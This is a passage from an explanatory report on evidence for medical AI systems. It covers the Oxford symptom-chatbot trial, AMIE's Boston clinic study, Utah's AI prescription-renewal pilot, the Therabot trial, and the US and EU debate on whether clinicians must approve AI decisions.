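A University of Oxford trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, shows how much the results can change when a person replaces the simulated patient. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use, such as a search engine.

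When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the comparison group at choosing the level of care, and they were less likely to name a relevant condition.

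Participants often left out important details when they described the problem. The models usually mentioned a relevant condition during the conversation, but participants did not always include it in their answers. The participants were not ill. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully or take the advice more seriously, but they might also be frightened and describe it less clearly.

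Bean and colleagues also ran tests with AI-simulated users, which did better than the human participants. The simulated users' results did not reliably predict how people performed with each model. This is a reason to be cautious about MIRA's results, which also depended on conversations with a simulated patient.

The chatbots in the Oxford trial were general-purpose models, and the user had to decide what to tell them. A system that asks the questions, as a doctor does, might get better information.

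### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google designed AMIE, short for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, to lead the patient interview. It keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and missing information, which it uses to choose its next question. It then summarizes the information it has gathered and asks the patient to correct any mistakes before it suggests possible diagnoses.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE at a primary care practice in Boston. The study later appeared in *The Lancet* (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). One hundred adults completed a text chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and 98 then saw a clinician. AMIE gave patients a list of possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. The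 clinician received a summary and the full transcript. AMIE also wrote a plan for tests and treatment, but neither the patient nor the clinician saw it.

A physician watched every chat live on a video call, ready to stop it if a patient seemed at risk of harm, became very distressed because of the AI or asked to stop. No one had to stop any of the 100 chats, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study period, so a 3% rate would mean about 44 stopped chats if every patient had used AMIE.

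Brodeur and colleagues report that the supervising physicians made clarifications or corrections in three cases. In one, they checked that the patient did not have an emergency, and in another they explained when to seek emergency care. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. Supervisors also spoke to each patient afterwards to clear up any errors, so the study cannot show what patients would have done with AMIE's answers alone.

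The patients were also at lower risk than many who might use such a system. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and people seeking help for mental health problems. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer and had to have English listed as their main language.

Three physicians reviewed each patient's record eight weeks later to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis first for 56% of patients, in its top three for 75% and in its top seven for 90%. These figures may be too favorable. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the reviewers relied on a clinician's judgment. That clinician may have read AMIE's list before seeing the patient, so AMIE could have influenced the diagnosis used to score it.

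The clinicians did not see AMIE's plans. Other physicians rated both sets of plans without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of meeting the patient, and many had read AMIE's summary.

An earlier version of AMIE did better in a simulation with patient actors. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that 95% of AMIE's plans for the first visit were appropriate, compared with 72% of primary care physicians' plans. Those physicians had to use text chat, which they were not used to, and could not examine anyone. The Boston clinicians could examine patients who came in person and look up their medical history, which may be why AMIE did not have the same advantage over them.

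The clinicians generally liked the summaries. They completed surveys after 60 visits, but for 16 of these they had not had a chance to read AMIE's material. Of the other 44 visits, they said the material helped them prepare for 33 and had definitely or probably changed what they did in 25. The study shows that a closely supervised chatbot can take a useful history from selected patients, but it had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether changing what clinicians did helped patients. A randomized trial could test this by giving half of the patients the chat and comparing missed diagnoses, repeat visits and recovery.

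### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot meant to let an AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company, decide whether patients can renew drugs they already take for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows the safety and privacy terms of its contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) in *JAMA Health Forum*.

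The pilot began with a list of 192 drugs. The list leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to a May memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026). The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug or change a treatment plan. If the AI detects clinical uncertainty, it passes the request to a physician.

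The pilot has three phases. In the first, a licensed physician must approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. According to *JAMA Health Forum*, this requirement applies to the first 250 patients. After that, the AI is supposed to renew eligible prescriptions without prior approval, though clinicians will still oversee the program. On Liu and Liu's scale, this would move the pilot from A2 to A3.

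In the most recent published accounts, Doctronic's Utah pilot had not reached the point where the AI issues renewals by itself. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, which covers results released in May, describes the pilot as still in its first phase. The agreement runs for 12 months, according to Deseret News (2026). None of the published results cover renewals without a physician's involvement, so the pilot has so far tested an advisory system.

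ACDIS reports in *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and passed the other 28% to a physician. Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew. They therefore disagreed with about six or seven recommended renewals per 100 requests, and those renewals would have gone ahead if the AI had been acting alone.

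This rate of disagreement is much higher than in the Chinese insulin trial, where physicians rejected about 1% of the software's doses. It is also higher than in Doctronic's earlier data. Before the pilot, the company told regulators that its treatment plans matched physicians' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to Medical Economics. But choosing a treatment in urgent care is a different task from renewing a long-term drug, so that figure was not a good estimate of how often physicians would agree with the software in the pilot.

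Agreement is an imperfect measure of safety. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. The reviewers also knew what the AI had recommended, and automation bias could have made them more likely to agree. Disagreements, on the other hand, may be minor. In the pilot's early reports, Doctronic classified all of them as no more than a "minor-to-moderate risk," according to the state's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

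### What the software may not know about the patient

The AI can check which drugs pharmacies have dispensed to a patient, but it may not have the patient's full medical record. It could therefore miss a fall in kidney function, or a doctor's note that the patient should stop the drug. The Utah office acknowledges that such information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers, but points out that telehealth doctors and pharmacists often renew drugs without a full record too. In May it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, without making either a condition of renewal.

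The office argued that a stricter rule would add little safety because the drug list already excludes the medicines for which a full record matters most. But in the same memo, it proposes requiring recent blood tests for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list, and up-to-date laboratory results for patients on certain drugs that prevent clots. It also proposes asking patients on clot-preventing drugs about bleeding before each renewal, and removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, from the list. These changes would make the pilot safer, but they also weaken the office's argument because they suggest that the original list included some drugs poorly suited to automatic renewal.

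Medical bodies have objected to the pilot, and TechTarget reports that Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend it.

### Does the pilot measure whether patients benefit?

Faster renewals could help patients who would otherwise run out of their medicine. The Utah office cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking their medication as prescribed. Faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths, because people also skip drugs when they forget, dislike the side effects or can't afford them. Utah pharmacists can already give many patients an emergency refill without a doctor's authorization, which further reduces the potential benefit.

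The state plans to track refill speed, whether patients keep taking their drugs, safety, cost and the effect on clinics' work. Of these measures, only some safety events would count as patient outcomes. About three months into the pilot, the office wrote on its status page that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. It also reported no serious safety incidents, but it relied on Doctronic or the public to report them. A patient whose kidneys slowly got worse on a renewed drug might never connect the decline to the drug, and so might not report it.

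In the next phase, Utah could compare advice and action directly by randomly assigning patients to renewals with or without a physician's prior approval. It could then compare the groups' days without medication, emergency visits and harmful reactions. Removing the approval step might improve patients' health if approval takes a week, but it can hardly do so if a physician usually approves a renewal within an hour.

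### Therapy by chatbot

The best evidence on patient outcomes from a language model comes from mental health care. Therabot is a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College trained to hold conversations based on cognitive behavioral therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. In 2025, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues published a randomized trial in *NEJM AI* of 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list.

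Participants in the Therabot group received prompts to use it for four weeks and could keep using it for another four. Their symptoms improved more than those of people on the waiting list. The table gives the average fall in symptom scores. Each condition has its own scale, so the rows can't be compared.

| Symptoms | Therabot, 4 weeks | Waiting list, 4 weeks | Therabot, 8 weeks | Waiting list, 8 weeks |
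|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 6.1 | 2.6 | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| Generalized anxiety | 2.3 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Eating disorder | 9.8 | 1.7 | 10.2 | 3.7 |

Unlike the MIRA, AMIE and Utah studies, the Therabot trial measured a patient outcome. After eight weeks, depression scores had improved by 3.7 points more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group, on a scale from 0 to 27. But the waiting-list group had also improved, by 4.2 points, so about half of the Therabot group's improvement would probably have happened without the chatbot.

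A waiting list is also a weak comparison. Participants reported their own symptoms and knew whether they were getting treatment, so hope or disappointment could have affected their answers. People who expect treatment soon may put off looking for help elsewhere. The trial can't show whether Therabot is better than a simpler app or another kind of regular attention, or how it compares with a human therapist.

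Therabot is hard to classify as either advising or acting. A suggestion to try a breathing exercise is advice, because the user can ignore it. But in talking therapy the conversation is much of the treatment, and Therabot delivered it without anyone approving each reply. In that sense it was more autonomous than AMIE, whose conversations a physician could interrupt, or the first phase of the Utah pilot.

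Staff monitored Therabot's replies during the trial and contacted participants if a reply was inappropriate or someone seemed to be in danger, as Brodeur and colleagues note in their review of earlier systems. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct its replies, such as when it gave medical advice. The trial therefore tested a chatbot with a safety team, and a company that offered a similar chatbot without one could not assume the same benefits.

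Staff would find it hard to read every message on a service with many thousands of users. The health company Alan has physicians rate each reply from its chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes, according to Brodeur and colleagues. Reviewing replies after they are sent means patients don't have to wait, but a harmful message can reach someone before a physician sees it. A trial could randomly assign patients to receive replies immediately, with review afterwards, or only after a clinician had approved them. Therabot's trial did not compare these arrangements.

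## Arguments for and against removing the clinician's approval

Utah's plan to let software renew prescriptions without a physician's approval is part of a wider dispute over whether that approval helps patients. In August 2026, *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that:

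- AI alone rivals or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
- When AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone at a task, a physician who corrects its work is likely to make the results worse.
- AI alone is therefore likely to give better care at these tasks than physicians do with or without AI, and will probably be ready for some workflows, perhaps many, by 2030.

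Those who argue for removing the clinician's approval disagree with, among others, the physician Robert Wachter, who expects the best care to come from doctors aided by AI and calls AI-only care medicine's "economy class."

Two of the four have a financial interest. According to Medical Economics, Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company whose chief executive is Neal Khosla. These ties are a reason to check their evidence closely, but they don't make them wrong. The physicians' organizations on the other side also have an interest, since they represent the people whose work AI might replace.

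### Does AI beat physicians at the five tasks?

Much of the evidence comes from simulations and written cases. Medical Economics reports that, across 159 simulated consultations, physicians judged Google's AMIE better than doctors at drawing out the patient's complaint (97% favorable ratings, against 50%) and taking a medical history (85%, against 50%). In another study, OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while twenty internists did so in 15.9% of the 302 they reviewed.

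Only one of the main examples that Medical Economics lists involved treating real patients. In that small trial, by Nayak and colleagues, a smart speaker adjusted insulin doses using fixed rules, so the trial is better evidence for changing doses more often than for an AI's clinical judgment.

The claim is most convincing for diagnosis from a written case. It is weaker for getting information from patients, because people in the Oxford trial often left out important details when they described a medical problem to a chatbot. It is also weaker for choosing tests, because language models recommended far more expensive care than physicians did in one comparison.

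Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They add that a few studies since 2024 found that physicians did as well as AI or better, for example with unusual cases, and that language models can still behave unpredictably when researchers try to make them fail. But most of the studies they reviewed did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so the results may understate what newer systems can do.

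### Does a physician's review make the result worse?

In *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), an interview with Chief Healthcare Executive, Emanuel gives the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. By the team accuracy formula given earlier, a doctor who corrected half of the AI's errors would still lower overall accuracy by overriding more than about one in 2,000 of its correct answers, which few people could avoid doing.

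However, o3 was right only 60% of the time on the complex cases. At that accuracy, a reviewer helps if they are more than 1.5 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to override a right one. Physicians might still fall short of that ratio on cases they find so hard. If they corrected 10% of the errors, review would lower accuracy if they also overrode more than about 7% of the correct answers. The effect of review on everyday cases depends on how accurate the AI is on those cases and how often doctors are wrong. Emanuel told Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients.

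The claim also goes further than the medical evidence. Adding a person clearly worsened results across the broader collection of 106 experiments, but most of those experiments were outside medicine.

A hospital can have clinicians review only some of the AI's results. In the Stockholm mammography study, radiologists could have removed most of the AI's false alarms by discussing only the scans it flagged.

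### From better decisions to healthier patients

Even if AI alone makes better decisions, patients may not end up healthier. The physician Sumant Ranji makes this objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, drawing on decades of attempts to improve hospital care. Hospitals adopted many process measures because they were easy to record, and some turned out to have little to do with patients' health. Ranji thinks AI research could repeat the mistake because it mostly measures separate steps, such as choosing a test or following a guideline.

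His example is the Kenyan trial, in which AI advice improved clinicians' notes but did not lower the rate of treatment failure. The trial supports his general point, but it is weak evidence against autonomous AI because it was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit and clinicians often disregarded the advice. Emanuel and colleagues could cite the same trial to argue for taking the decision away from clinicians.

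The cardiologist Eric Topol objected similarly that AI's claimed superiority "remains unproven" because the studies did not take place in real-world medicine. Emanuel agrees that AI needs testing in real clinics and blames the lack of such testing on missing rules for regulation, liability and payment. This is probably part of the explanation, but researchers have already run randomized trials of automatic insulin pumps, ventilators and eye exams. Those trials tested narrow tasks with clear limits. Developers of language models could also start by testing one task and measuring a patient outcome, instead of waiting for rules that would cover a general-purpose AI doctor.

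### The positions of physicians' organizations

The American Medical Association (AMA) uses the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI should assist physicians. It released a framework with the Digital Medicine Society that keeps physicians responsible for weighing evidence, uncertainty and each patient's goals. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, AMA chief executive John Whyte asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. He also said that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practicing medicine.

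Whyte and Emanuel are partly arguing about different things. Emanuel and colleagues limit their claim to cognitive tasks and accept that people will still have to perform surgery and deliver babies. Whether a task counts as practicing medicine does not determine whether clinicians or AI do it better. Whyte's chest-pain example is stronger if the point is that someone has to examine the patient and act within minutes, which a language model cannot do alone.

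The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, argued in a June letter to Utah's Medical Licensing Board that renewals are less routine than they look, because a refill request can be a chance to notice side effects or a worsening illness. It also argued that agreement between Doctronic's AI and the company's physicians does not establish that the AI is safe on its own. The college urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair. It wants evaluations to check whether the AI misses important problems, wrongly approves or denies refills, or works less well for underserved groups.

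These are sensible things to measure, but the evaluation should measure physicians' renewals in the same way. A doctor who approves a refill between appointments may not ask about side effects either. In its letter, the college also warns about automation bias, but this supports its position less clearly than it suggests. If physicians tend to trust the software too much, their approval is a weaker safeguard.

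### Access where there is no clinician

Without AI, patients who cannot get an appointment may get no care at all. Alon Bergman, a health policy researcher, told Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that using AI to make existing clinicians more productive cannot close a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians. He argues that only systems that work with little or no supervision can expand capacity. For someone who would otherwise wait weeks, even "economy class" care that falls short of a good doctor's might be a large improvement.

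Bergman may underestimate how many patients a doctor could handle by approving an AI's work. A doctor who spends 20 minutes with each patient sees three an hour. If an AI did the interview and drafted a plan, and the doctor needed three minutes to check it, the same doctor could approve 20 plans an hour. But a three-minute check might miss most of the errors.

AI also cannot supply everything that a clinic without doctors lacks. Under Bergman's plan, the AI would pass serious cases to a person, but a rural patient may have no one nearby to take over. Autonomous eye screening increased access partly because a staff member was there to take the photographs. Patients with abnormal results still needed a specialist.

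### Speed

Requiring the clinician's approval does the most harm when a delay of seconds or minutes matters, as with a defibrillator. Approval is also least useful then, because nobody has time to check the software's reasoning. When a decision can wait, requiring approval may do almost no harm, as in the Chinese insulin trial.

Between these extremes, a hospital could let the software act and have a clinician review the decision soon afterwards. This works for an action that someone can reverse, such as ordering a blood test, but not for giving insulin, because no one can remove it once it is in the patient's body.

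### The same error in many patients

A fault in widely used software can harm every patient to whom it applies, whereas a doctor's mistaken belief about a drug can harm only that doctor's patients. If a system renews 100,000 prescriptions a month and has a faulty rule for a drug that accounts for 1% of them, it would make 1,000 bad renewals in the first month.

If 500 physicians shared the work of approving those renewals, each would see about two of the faulty ones. They might stop some of them, but each would have little chance of recognizing the pattern. Someone looking at all the data together could find it sooner and correct the error everywhere at once, which is impossible with a mistaken belief held by hundreds of doctors. Central monitoring is therefore a better safeguard against repeated errors than approval alone, although physicians' rejections would be among the most useful data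 to monitor.

Software can also change after a hospital has tested it. Many products rely on another company's language model, and that company may update it. In August 2026, the FDA asked for ideas on how manufacturers should detect and respond to such updates, according to an analysis by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

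### Patients unlike those the AI learned from

An AI may perform well on average but badly for types of patients that were rare in its training data. A clinician might notice a mismatch, such as a frail patient whose record looks reassuring. Without a clinician, the patient may be the only person who could spot the mistake. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that patient-facing AI may need tighter controls for this reason.

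Developers can design the AI to pass uncertain cases to a person. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses a study comparing AI with physicians in virtual urgent care, where the AI was not confident enough to make a recommendation in 21% of cases. The study covered mainly simple respiratory and urinary complaints, so the share could be higher in an ordinary clinic. Passing on these cases is safer than guessing, but only if the AI can identify the ones it is likely to get wrong. The clinic would also still need someone to see perhaps a fifth of the patients.

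Doctors also make mistakes with patients unlike those they usually see, so the AI's errors are best compared with doctors' errors in the same patients. Bergman wants every health system to test a product on its own patients before relying on it. He cites the Epic sepsis model as evidence that a vendor's good results may not hold elsewhere.

### Liability

When a physician approves a treatment, an identifiable person can be held responsible if it harms the patient. Without that approval, the patient might have a claim against the developer, the clinic or the company that supplied the underlying model. epocrates, a medical reference service, notes that current liability rules assume a supervising human. The American College of Physicians wants clear lines of responsibility before Utah reduces physicians' review.

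Having a named physician approve a decision makes it easier to assign blame, but does not by itself make the decision safer. A physician who is liable for hundreds of approvals and has no time to check them may be blamed for errors that nobody could realistically have caught. Another might reject good recommendations to avoid liability. Legislators could instead make the developer or the clinic liable, which would give more responsibility to the organizations that can fix the software. They could do this without knowing whether autonomous care is better, so uncertainty over liability justifies requiring approval only until the rules are settled.

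### Consent and trust

The American College of Physicians argues that patients should know when AI is involved in their care and what its limits are. Patients can agree to use an autonomous system without agreeing to each action. For example, people who choose an automatic insulin pump accept thousands of dose changes in advance, and they can switch the controller off. Consent means less when the only alternative is waiting several weeks, or when the patient is unconscious.

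Emanuel expects the public to forgive a death caused by a machine less readily than one caused by a person. If so, a single well-publicized death could turn patients against a system that prevents more deaths than it causes. Distrust could also affect outcomes directly, because a patient who doubts that anyone checked a prescription may not take the drug. A trial could measure this effect only if patients knew whether a clinician was approving their prescriptions.

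### When approval is only a formality

A clinician who approves everything adds delay and cost without changing the AI's accuracy. Approval could even be harmful if a hospital monitors the software less closely because a clinician approves its output. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI.

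The approval rate cannot show whether reviewers are paying attention. Physicians in the Chinese insulin trial accepted nearly every dose, as we would expect if the software were excellent or the doctors inattentive. Utah's physicians rejected more of the AI's recommendations, so their review was more than a formality, though some of those rejections could have been mistakes. A hospital could test reviewers' attention by adding known errors to the cases awaiting approval and counting how many they stop, with safeguards to keep the errors from reaching patients. It would also need to count the correct recommendations they reject.

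### How US rules favor software that a clinician can check

In the United States, whether a clinician can check the software's reasoning affects how much evidence its developer needs. A 2016 law excluded some decision support from the definition of a medical device, and the FDA explains how it applies the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

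- It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as heart tracings or continuous glucose readings.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results and treatment guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision and is not meant to replace or direct that person's judgment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

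The FDA (2026, version of January 29) does not intend to enforce device requirements for, for example, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, it is a device, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review an urgent recommendation. Software that makes recommendations to patients rather than professionals is also a device, although the FDA does not enforce the requirements for some low-risk products.

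Under the 2022 guidance, software generally had to offer a list of options. Since the January revision, the FDA tolerates a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Covington also points out that the FDA did not explain how generative AI tools, such as chatbots for clinicians, could meet the conditions.

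These rules probably help explain why so much advisory software has little outcome evidence. A developer whose product qualifies for the exclusion does not need FDA clearance, so the FDA gives it no reason to run a trial. If the developer removed the clinician's approval, the product would usually become a device and need more evidence. To qualify for the exclusion, the software must let a clinician review its reasoning, but the developer does not have to show that clinicians catch its errors. The FDA does suggest that some developers may need to test whether people can use the information provided.

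The FDA may treat generative AI differently. In its August discussion paper, it proposed judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. According to the FDA's announcement, the paper also describes a "competency assessment" loosely modeled on how physicians train, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. Covington reports that the agency asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the manufacturer monitored it closely afterwards. That could let autonomous products reach patients sooner, but monitoring without a comparison group would not show whether they did better than advisory ones. The paper is not draft guidance, and Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years.

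### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, a category that includes many medical devices. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires oversight proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy. The people responsible must be able to monitor the system, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The article requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems. It does not require anyone to approve each medical decision, so an automatic insulin controller that its wearer can monitor and switch off could probably comply.

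The article also requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on developers does not adequately address the system's design and the setting in which people use it. Experiments suggest a similar concern, since a doctor can know about automation bias and still accept wrong advice.

The EU has postponed these requirements for AI in medical devices until August 2, 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which made this change, also lets the Commission limit some of the AI Act's requirements where product law gives equal protection. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* says that medical devices remain subject to both sets of rules for now.

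This could still change. The European Parliament's public health committee has approved a revision of the medical device rules that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could put patients at risk. Its members earn money from such checks, but the concern is reasonable for software that acts alone, because an independent check before sale may be the last outside examination before the software treats patients.

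### Licensing AI like a doctor

Some researchers would license autonomous AI much as states license physicians. Bressman, Shachar and Stern raised the idea in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), when Congress was considering a bill to let AI prescribe drugs without human sign-off. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel developed a version of it in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026). Wachter and Emanuel agree on how to regulate autonomous AI but disagree about whether it will provide the best care.

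Bergman described the licensing process to Penn LDI. An AI would first have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and pass any relevant specialty exams. It would then work in a clinic as a resident does, with clinicians supervising it and reviewing its cases. If it performed adequately, it would get a one- or two-year license for specific tasks in that setting, such as taking histories and suggesting next steps but not prescribing. A new federal office would run the system, and the clinic using the AI would have to monitor it and report harm.

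Exams are the weakest part of the plan. They work for people partly because those who pass usually have other abilities that the exams do not test, such as noticing that a patient looks much sicker than the chart suggests. A language model can pass without those abilities, and the NOHARM study found that scores on medical knowledge tests were only moderately correlated with safety.

The supervised period would reveal more, but a short one could miss rare errors. If reviewers found no serious errors in 1,000 visits, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000. Reviewers can judge only what they see, so the clinic would also need to follow patients afterwards to find missed diagnoses.

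*Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial on the 2025 proposal, points to the practical problems of deciding who is responsible for a licensed AI and finding regulators with enough expertise. Licensing boards can discipline a doctor, but if they suspended an AI's license, every clinic that depends on it could have to close.

States may act before Congress does. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would create separate licenses for informational and autonomous AI and set risk levels by the patient's condition. It would also declare that regulators must not use the rules to protect human clinicians' economic interests. That would stop a state from requiring a clinician's approval just to preserve doctors' jobs, but regulators would still need evidence on whether approval protects patients. They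 could collect it during the supervised period, with a randomized comparison like the one suggested earlier for Utah.
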